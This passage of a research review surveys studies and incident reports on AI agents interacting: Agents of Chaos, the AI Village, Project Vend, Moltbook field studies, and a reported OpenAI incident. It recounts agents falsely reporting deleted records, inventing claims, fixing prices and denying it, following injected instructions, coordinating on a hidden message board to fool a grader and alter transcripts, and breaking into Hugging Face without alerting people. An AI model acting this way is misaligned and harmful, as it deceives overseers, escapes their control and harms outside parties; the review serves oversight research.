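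In another case, a researcher who was upset that Ash had published their name demanded that it erase all trace of them. Ash deleted the names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the conversation was still in its context window. Ash also said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute the channel and kept answering whenever somebody new wrote to it.

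These failures require tool access but not a second agent. They matter for oversight because an owner or monitor that relies on an agent's summary will make the same error. Checking the mailbox revealed the truth about the secret password, which reading more of Ash's messages would not have done.

### What the study can establish

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so the cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They also did not try the same attacks on comparison agents that lacked memory, a shell or contact with other agents.

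The two models are also hard to compare because all the Kimi agents were on one server and all the Claude agents on the other. The three communication cases that did harm centre on Ash, a Kimi agent, while the two that helped involve only Doug and Mira, the Claude agents. This difference could come from the models, the owners or which attacks people tried on which agents. Both Claude agents also failed by carrying out file commands for people who were not their owners.

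People also started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw's timers often failed to fire. An upgrade during the study fixed some of the faults, but the agents still rarely used the timers to pursue a goal. Ash kept asking for detailed instructions when told to act on its own. The study therefore provides good evidence about how agents behave under pressure from people, but little about what they do when left to themselves.

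The missing tool for deleting email and the faulty timers are clearly contingent faults in the sense introduced earlier. Shapira and colleagues count prompt injection as fundamental, and they think both the constitution and the impersonation exploited it. Some faults are partly contingent and partly fundamental. For example, developers can give an agent a private workspace, but the agent may still post private information in a public channel if it does not track who can read what.

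A system can sometimes remain safe despite a fundamental weakness in its model. If the harness accepted deletion commands only from the owner's permanent Discord ID, the impersonation would fail even if it convinced Ash. The constitution is harder to block this way because its rules reached Ash through a link in Ash's own memory and called for actions Ash had permission to take. Shapira and colleagues point out that the agents could install software and rewrite their own instructions but could not reliably recognise when to hand a decision back to their owner. Giving agents better tools without improving this judgement could make the mismatch more dangerous.

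### The AI Village

The AI Village, which the research initiative AI Digest has run since April 2025, better shows how agents behave when nobody has been invited to attack them. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers its first nine months, when 19 models worked on 16 open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is an outside observer's account of the Village after it had grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours a day.

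Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory file, and all of them share a group chat. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. Kozobarich observes that after enough summaries, only the conclusions remain and the doubts about them are lost.

In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Every other agent accepted that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. In what may be the same episode, Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day searching for a document that did not exist. When people told them so, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting, because their logs recorded them discussing and looking for the document. An agent that later wrote a history of the Village described this as choosing to trust "their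 collective experience over official pronouncements".

The agents usually accept corrections from people, but a correction sent as just another message may not override what they have already written down. This happened again in a game where some agents were secret saboteurs. The group voted out an agent after a technical failure, and the staff explained the next day that the failure had been genuine. The agents acknowledged this but kept their decision, and one recorded in its memory that the agent they had voted out had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

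Claims stored in memory could also become exaggerated over time. During a project to reduce poverty, the agents built a website that helped people check which benefits they could receive. They offered it to the charity Heifer International, which sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the website was useful and included it in later messages. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

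According to Tekofsky, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails during this campaign and a similar one for a game. Most contained invented claims, but only dozens reached a real address. The staff discovered this and later told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought for deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. Other false statements came without a stated intention. For example, when o3 couldn't find real data, it often filled the gap with plausible placeholders and later treated them as genuine. A monitor that searched only for stated intentions would have missed these errors. Nobody counted all the false statements, so the share that such a monitor would catch is unknown.

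The agents sometimes drifted off task together. When asked for ways to use a tool for hiring people to do physical tasks, they settled on a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, they had praised and expanded one another's suggestions into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made some sense given the previous one. But agents also drifted individually. Tekofsky reports that o3 and GPT-5 spent weeks on spreadsheets instead of their assigned goals.

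Agents' attempts to correct one another had mixed results. They gave one another "therapy nudges" to break out of loops and to check the real source of a bug. In the sabotage game, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied saying so. Claude Opus 4.5 had noticed the admission, and Opus 4.6 produced logs showing when the message was sent. Sonnet kept denying it, and the agent that had raised the alarm apologised for "amplifying unverified information". By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in the logs, even though they were accurate.

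The same game produced a false alarm about hidden messages. DeepSeek, another of the models, mistook irregular spacing in GPT-5's code for a secret signature, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The rules required some agents to deceive the others, so the agents were likely to be more suspicious than usual, but the episode shows that agents used to look for covert communication can report it where there is none.

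In the Village, a single agent working on one of the goals was typically about as effective as the whole group. In a gaming contest, agents copied one another's choices, and the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without sharing through the group chat, each agent stuck with the first game it tried. These comparisons measured performance, and Tekofsky does not say whether false claims or drift became rarer without contact. Each model also had only one running copy with one history, so its habits could come from its accumulated notes.

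*Agents of Chaos* involved constant human attention, and the Village also had some human supervision. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists the human role in the Village as "setup-only", but staff stopped agents from misleading experiment participants about payment and ethics approval, and eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading false information.

Human help also affected the results. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) compares fundraisers run by agents in 2025 and 2026. The later agents did more impressive work but raised less, partly because people could no longer help them in the chat and partly because AI fundraisers were less novel by then.

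Newer models avoid some of the early problems. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 did not invent resources or abandon goals as o3 had. But the sabotage game included Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, and the group still trusted a confident denial over its logs. Kozobarich expects better models to make fewer individual mistakes but doubts that this alone will fix how groups decide what to believe.

### Project Vend

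Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one agent managing another. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because it gave too many discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved or denied Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. The two agents communicated in their own Slack channel.

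Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Seymour Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which reduced the shop's revenue too. Anthropic concludes that the business may have begun to make money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, much as Doug and Mira relied on the same flawed identity check.

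The manager also drifted off topic. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had talked all night and ended up sending messages about "eternal transcendence". On another occasion, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem, and Seymour Cash was ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The employee could catch the error because people could see the discussion.

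Other changes worked better. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer, and assigned custom merchandise to a third agent with a clearly separate role. More forceful instructions eventually reduced the all-night conversations. Claudius also had no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

The before-and-after comparison cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic also upgraded the model, added tools and rewrote the instructions. Employees also enjoyed tricking Claudius. One convinced it, without evidence, that a vote had taken place, and it then announced that a staff member was the new chief executive. The all-night conversations are better evidence of what the agents do unprompted, since Anthropic does not describe anyone provoking them.

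Agents can also cooperate in ways no owner asked for. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports on a later simulation by Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, in which agents ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 arranged with its competitors to fix prices and raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. The agents were told to maximise profit and the market was simulated, so this is weaker evidence about real businesses than the office shop. But unlike Ash's endless background programs, price-fixing requires more than one agent.

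## Field studies of public agent networks

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents are supposed to post, though people can read it. It opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit, with comments, votes and topic communities called "submolts". Its agents belong to owners who have never met, whereas one team runs every agent in the AI Village. Within days of its opening, accounts on the site had founded a religion about crustaceans, published manifestos against humanity and claimed to be inventing a secret language.

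Some researchers see Moltbook as a working example of agents influencing one another at scale. Others think people drove much of the notable content and the agents' replies were shallow. Studies of the conversations mostly support the second view, but they reveal little about whether agents later acted on what they had read.

### How an agent joins and returns

An owner begins by giving an OpenClaw agent the Moltbook skill, a file of instructions called skill.md. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe what happens next:

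1. The agent registers with a single request to the site, and its owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X.
2. The skill tells the agent to add an entry to its HEARTBEAT.md checklist.
3. Whenever 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, this entry tells the agent to download another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow it.
4. The downloaded file tells the agent to read the feed and perhaps to comment or post.

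The agent therefore takes instructions up to twice an hour from a file that its owner does not control. The linked "constitution" that Ash followed had the same weakness.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 of their own agents on the site and published the checklist the agents followed. On each visit, an agent fetched the 25 newest posts, commented on some of them, voted, and saved the time of the visit. Nothing required it to remember what it had read. But an OpenClaw agent can write a note about a post or install a skill that the post recommends, and part of the post may remain in the summary when the harness compresses a long session. The agent can then act on this material later, while working for its owner. Reading strangers' posts also exposes the agent to untrusted content, which is one part of Willison's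 lethal trifecta.

### How many agents took part

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) puts the number of registered agents at about 2.6 million. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2.8 million three weeks after the launch. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts from only about 121,000 accounts in the first 40 days.

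Registration numbers were easy to inflate. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts. Wilson and colleagues report that by April the site listed just over 200,000 agents whose owners it had verified.

Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms, because nearly every X account linked to an agent was linked to only one agent. But 71% of those accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many accounts like that.

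### Who was behind the posts

Some of the evidence for human involvement is direct. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Moltbook's exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. Li also found that four accounts wrote roughly a third of all comments in the early data, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single script.

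Li then tried to estimate human influence across the whole site from the rhythm of posting. An agent that follows a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it by hand should disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days, and 9,838 accounts had posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous because their coefficient of variation was below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced because theirs was above 1.0. The other 29.9% fell in between.

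These labels are much less certain than they sound. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Its CoV is then √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 even with no human involved. Conversely, a person's advertising script that runs on a timer would count as autonomous.

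On 5 February, during the study, the site also shortened its recommended interval from a few hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted every four hours for a week and then every half hour for five days would score about 1.2. Li's method would classify it as human-influenced, even though it had followed the site's schedule. The results are quite different over shorter periods. From 7 to 10 February, 39.3% of active accounts posted regularly.

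*Autoreflection* (2026) makes a similar objection. Regular timing is good evidence of automation, but an agent can post irregularly because somebody mentioned it, the site limited its requests or its owner's laptop shut down. Zerhoudi and colleagues even treat irregular bursts as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing. These accounts typically left less than four minutes between actions, a pace few people could keep up.

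Li's attempts to validate the labels are inconclusive. Neither promotional language nor the characteristics of the owners' X accounts were significantly associated with the timing categories. The remaining test used a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and explains that the regular agents had to wait for their owners to log them in again. Elsewhere, Li contradicts this by attributing a rise in regular posting over the following days to agents that needed no manual reconfiguration and came back before their owners did.

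The paper's best-known claim is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. Li could classify the timing of only four of the originators. Four accounts picked at random from those Li classified would have about a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones, so this result is weak evidence that people started the themes. One of the other two themes, agents' talk of "my human", came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li takes this as a sign that these posts depended on people, but a passing fashion could have produced the same drop.

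People can also influence what their agents post without prompting each post. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared 43 features of their topics, values, emotions and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 1.9% overlap between owners and agents, but they compared short profile descriptions, which contain much less information than a history of posts. The resemblance could come from instructions the owner wrote or from what the agent picked up while working for them.

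Wilson and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly written instructions can affect an agent's behavior. Changing only the personality file, SOUL.md, moved the average length of an agent's posts and comments from 9 words to 261, while different models produced averages between 92 and 216. Each condition had only one agent, but the gap between 9 and 261 words is unlikely to be chance, especially since the 9-word agent was instructed to speak rarely.

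### Whether agents changed one another

Li and colleagues, who did not write *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested whether agents came to write more like the posts they had commented on. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then checked whether an agent's posts were closer to the post it had commented on after the comment than before. On average they were not, and the results were much the same for random posts from the same day. Votes also had no visible effect. An agent's next posts were no closer to its popular posts than to its unpopular ones.

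This is good evidence against a broad convergence in what agents wrote, but the test could easily miss a brief influence. With 20 posts on each side of a comment, suppose one later post copied the target exactly and the other 19 kept a similarity of 0.2, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average would rise only from 0.2 to 0.24. The test could also miss an agent that installed a program recommended in a post but kept writing about the same subjects.

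Agents seldom held back-and-forth conversations. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, 85.6% of threads had no replies to any comment, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Chen and colleagues found that 93% of 1.55 million comments were independent responses to a post. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which used a later and larger collection, also found mostly one-way exchanges, and considerably more back-and-forth on Reddit.

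The reported share of flat threads is probably too high, because the crawler captured only some of the deeper replies and Zerhoudi and colleagues recollected complete threads for just 7,243 busy posts. The agents' silence under their own posts may also be due more to their checklist than to their abilities, since heartbeat.md did not ask them to look for replies to those posts until about 1 March. But after the site added this check as the top priority, agents did not return to their posts more often in the four days of data that remained.

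Moods did not spread much either. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) found that negative posts attracted many more replies than others, but the replies were mostly neutral. They found little evidence that negativity carried over from one day to the next. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes differences between communities to which agents they attract, not to agents adapting to one another, which suggests that language would not spread much between agents either.

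Together, these results are strong evidence against describing Moltbook as a society whose members learn from each other, but weaker evidence that it is safe. A harmful instruction can work without a conversation, since an agent only has to read it once and act on it. The harm to the agent's owner is the same whether another agent or a person wrote the post.

### One file that reached many agents

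The best evidence that text on Moltbook changed agents' behaviour comes from the site's files. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of these files to date six changes to the instructions, then compared activity before and after each change. Four of the changes are shown here.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on its first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
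| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post appears, and looser rules on following | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post merely because time had passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

There was no control group, and other things were changing at the same time. If the server enforced the limits on new agents, their activity would have fallen whether or not they read the rules. The number of cryptocurrency posts fell steeply, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because overall posting dropped too. The halving in March followed an unusual surge and is based on four days of data.

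Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents largely ignored general advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. But the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% after upvoting was added to the checklist. The larger changes are consistent with agents following the file they download, and those changes came from the operator, not from other agents. This is still a serious concern for oversight, because anyone who took control of the file could reach every agent on the default schedule within about half an hour.

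### Instructions and skills in posts

Agents on Moltbook also wrote posts that could help spread useful skills or warnings about bad ones. In one popular post quoted by Chen and colleagues, an agent described a skill it had built to turn a doctor's email newsletter into a podcast. In another, an agent warned that a scan of 286 skills on OpenClaw's public marketplace, now called ClawHub, had found one that stole passwords and was disguised as a weather tool.

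Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links from posts and comments, and 48.4% led to ClawHub. Four fifths of all links appeared in comments, almost always direct replies to a post. This pattern looks like automated spam, so ClawHub's large share may not reflect a busy trade in skills. The study counted links, not visits or installations, and nobody knows how many agents installed anything as a result.

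In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 posts for language that might lead an agent to act, and found it in 18.4%. Many of these posts were probably harmless, because a single word from their list was enough to count a post, and the list included ordinary words such as "do", "use" and "should". Replies to these posts were more likely to contain warnings than replies to other posts. Manik and Wang regard this as an early form of self-regulation, and it is the most encouraging sign of agents influencing one another. However, they identified the warnings by keywords too, and could not tell whether a warning stopped any agent from acting.

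Deliberate attacks were common enough for a regular visitor to encounter them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on the site and profiles two spam campaigns. Li cites a study by Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injections in 2.6% of content. If that rate applied evenly to new posts, an agent that read 25 new posts per visit would have about a 48% chance of seeing at least one injection each time. This measures exposure, and a well-defended agent might ignore every injection.

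### What the posts cannot show

In all of these studies, researchers could read what an agent posted, but not the memory, tool calls or owner's instructions behind it. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) notes that the public dataset it used contains no internal prompts. Manik and Wang had no record of tool use or of what happened after an agent read an instruction. It is also uncertain whether every account belongs to an agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that had made 6,384 posts in 15 days, which points to automation, but did not independently check that all the accounts were non-human.

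Researchers disagree about whether the agents on Moltbook had persistent memory. Li and colleagues list it among the site's features, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents that keep no memory between sessions. OpenClaw stores memory by default, but owners can change the set-up and other harnesses can connect to the site, so the answer may vary between agents, and researchers cannot determine it from posts alone.

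*OpenClaw as Language Infrastructure* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, covers 38 works on OpenClaw and Moltbook published by 10 March. Sixteen dealt mainly with public conversation, nine with agents' actions, eight with identity and provenance, and five with skills and other reusable material. Few connected these kinds of evidence. He and colleagues warn against mistaking visible speech for independent agency. The research concentrated on what was easiest to collect, and most of it cannot be used to trace a single instruction from a post to a memory file and then to a tool call.

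Wilson and colleagues owned their agents, which let them vary memory directly. Among agents told to check each action carefully, the one without memory posted in 11 communities and the one with memory in 4. Among agents free to act on their own judgement, the one without memory posted in 5 and the one with memory in 8. Wilson and colleagues suggest that lacking memory may encourage exploration, but with one agent per condition, these differences could easily be chance. They measured the agents' public writing and did not trace whether anything the agents read on Moltbook affected their later work elsewhere.

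Without agents' logs, a sudden burst of similar posts has several possible explanations, including a shared model, a change to heartbeat.md, one person with many accounts, and agents copying one another. A researcher could learn more by posting a harmless instruction to a group of test agents whose owners had agreed to share their logs, and wiping the memory of half the agents between visits.

### The site after its first weeks

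Chen and colleagues report that the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first 11 days to 1.7 by mid-February. Cryptocurrency spam flooded the site in between, and the site deleted at least 57,000 posts. Removing the spam did not restore the earlier level of commenting.

Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to Wilson and colleagues. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* counted 3.1 million posts on the site by 6 May, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* covers almost 3.3 million up to 31 July. These totals are a rough sign of decline. If the two collections are comparable, posting fell from about 31,000 a day before 6 May to about 1,700 a day after. They may not be comparable, because their comment counts are very different (1.7 million in the May collection and 17.7 million in the July one).

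Every field study described here used data from Moltbook, which also limits how far the findings apply to other networks. Li and colleagues list an earlier network, Chirper.ai, with around 65,000 agents. Moltbook's agents followed a checklist that for weeks gave them no reason to answer replies. Agents on a network with a different checklist, or on public wikis not built for agents, might behave quite differently.

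## Incident reports on agents that set up their own message boards

Moltbook was built for conversation between agents, but the agents there mostly posted without engaging with one another. Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI that were meant to work alone turned an internal software store into a message board, and hundreds of them used it to organise an attack on another company. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by two researchers from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Nobody staged these events as a test of communication between agents, so they are better evidence of what agents do unprompted than most experiments. But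 nobody can rerun them with one condition changed, and OpenAI held nearly all of the records.

### Notes in a package repository

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in containers, which are closed computing environments. Many agents need to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared login to Artifactory, a package repository that it ran internally. This let agents fetch packages without contacting the internet. They could also write files there that other agents could read, so the repository became shared storage, although OpenAI had provided it only for software.

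On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the repository, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have a copy, and wrote: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. The shared login allowed this, so they did not have to exploit a security flaw.

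OpenAI later found the same sequence elsewhere in its training records. An agent wrote a note to some shared system, often as external memory or to test what the system could do, and not necessarily for others to read. Another agent came across the note, inferred that other agents were present, and replied in the same place.

By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the repository. ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks in which the agent has to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents'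 traffic overloaded the repository. Two days later, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

### The second board

OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. By the next afternoon, some were leaving one another messages again. That evening, an agent started the board that most of the others would use. It had discovered hours earlier that it could create folders in the repository, and had since concluded that its task was impossible. After noticing that other agents were using the same repository, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Wijk and colleagues found that it did not know about the earlier board from that afternoon.

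Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, addressing around 25,000 of the messages to particular agents. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, collaboration between agents, and other abilities. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyber misuse switched off.

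The 1,200 participants were only a few per cent of the agents that OpenAI had launched, and they were not a random sample. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed an agent to do. A larger allowance could make an agent more willing to try forbidden methods or give it more time to come across the board, and the published figures cannot separate these effects.

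The unsolved tasks may not be exactly the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from ExploitGym that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, well above the 22% of tasks that went unsolved. One possible reason is that OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct, so agents could have "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating.

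### How the agents divided the work

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But after reading the academic paper on ExploitGym, they believed that a grader would check their transcripts (the records of what they had done) and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. They spent days looking for a way to fool this grader. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

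About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research. It split the problem into three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the agents' transcripts, and interfering with the grading. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the new agent.

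The agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. An agent could claim ownership of a file, post HOLD to delay a change to it, or post VETO to block the change. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later thanked it. Other agents followed the rules only in form. One allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a risky proposal and went ahead when none arrived.

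Some conventions took several attempts to catch on. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. A few hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently, and others copied it. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them had published keys by the end of 13 July. The signatures were meant to stop agents from impersonating one another, but they would also have made it harder for OpenAI to plant a false order. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had warned of this risk. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

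It is hard to say how much this organisation achieved. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. But the agents never found a general way to get past the grader, and some of the coordination may have distracted them from looking for one.

### Why agents risked their own tasks

An agent could not observe its own grading, because its run ended when it submitted an answer. But it could leave behind a small program that would report to the board once grading began. Only other agents would benefit from the report, and a malfunction might spoil the agent's own result. In other tests, agents deliberately crashed their own target programs to see what the system would replace them with, although they would almost certainly fail their tasks if the test went wrong.

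The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little of their budget left. In one early test, an agent agreed to try something that might crash it beyond recovery, and never reported back. Within ten minutes, the others were warning one another not to repeat the test.

In their chains of thought, the volunteers gave several reasons for agreeing. Many had already seen the calculated flag for their task and expected the grader to find it in their transcripts, so they called themselves "poisoned" and thought they had little to lose. One agent still had a very large budget and at first resisted ending its run early. It gave in after others urged it to, and concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

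An agent with little chance of passing has little to lose by running a test, but that does not explain why it would run one for others' benefit. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that a test would ruin this chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. Running the test would reduce the agent's own expected passes by 0.02 and increase the others' by a total of 3. An agent that counts only its own result should still refuse. The task instructions did not ask agents to help one another, yet many reasoned about their "peers" and what would help the "collective". Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that used what was on the board but left the shared work to others, and did not notice any.

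Recruiters also pressured volunteers. One volunteer promised to run a test, reasoning that it should "obey collective", but later tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that its chances were already ruined, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The volunteer then appears to have given in.

There were limits to what the agents would risk for the group, though. The agent that had invented the reporting program deleted its own copy minutes before submitting, because it estimated that the danger to its task outweighed the value of what other agents on the board would learn. This is consistent with an agent that gave some weight to the group but more to its own task.

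### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents hoped Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held records of earlier attempts at similar tasks, which might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face users exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Over the next three days, agents broke into part of the company's production systems, gained administrator access, and copied private data and code.

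Participation grew quickly once the attack began to work. When an agent first showed that it could read private files, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. Within hours, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some time were involved. Roughly 700 agents took part in total.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Only 25 had received an assignment. Most therefore joined because they had read about a promising opportunity, not because another agent had told them to. This differs from prompt injection, and a filter that looked for commands in messages would miss much of this kind of influence.

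The accounts differ somewhat on the main motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, since many already believed their tasks had no solution. The two motives are hard to separate because the same private records could have served both, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely.

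Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third found access to an email account and asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent complied. More often, the agents noted the problem and carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

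No agent tried to alert a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. They usually decided that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the board instead. The agents in the attack had no written warning like the one that worked in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, and nearly all ran on the same model.

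Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert.

### A record that outlasted the runs

OpenAI had not given these agents a memory that carried over from one run to the next, but the board served as one. The founder's notes were in the repository, so a new agent could use them to continue the research instead of starting again, even if the founder was no longer running.

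The board also preserved information within a single agent's run. The system sometimes reset a container to an earlier state, and the agent inside lost its memory of everything since then. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that found messages it had written but did not remember sending. Some agents apparently began to back up their own notes to the board, where everyone else could read them, so that the notes would survive a reset.

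Other agents used the record after most of the original group had stopped. A later group found the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository and used them to regain administrator access. These agents had not helped produce the keys, and they did not need to exchange messages with the agents that had.

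Whether an agent has persistent memory therefore depends on more than its harness. An agent with no memory file can still leave notes anywhere it can write and a later run can read. If other agents can read the notes, they are also messages. An owner who checks only the memory files and chat logs would miss both uses. Stopping the agents is not enough either, since later agents can read the notes and continue the work.

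OpenAI cleared the repository on 6 July, which removed the record, but the agents had a new board two days later. OpenAI points out that the internal research model underwent training while the first board existed. That training could have stored the habit of looking for other agents in the model's weights, which clearing the repository would not change. The founding agent took about seven hours to go from creating its first folder to asking for help, which fits a general habit better than a memorised procedure.

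### The German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026), published on 4 September, described a second case, this time on the public internet. It reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had been edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

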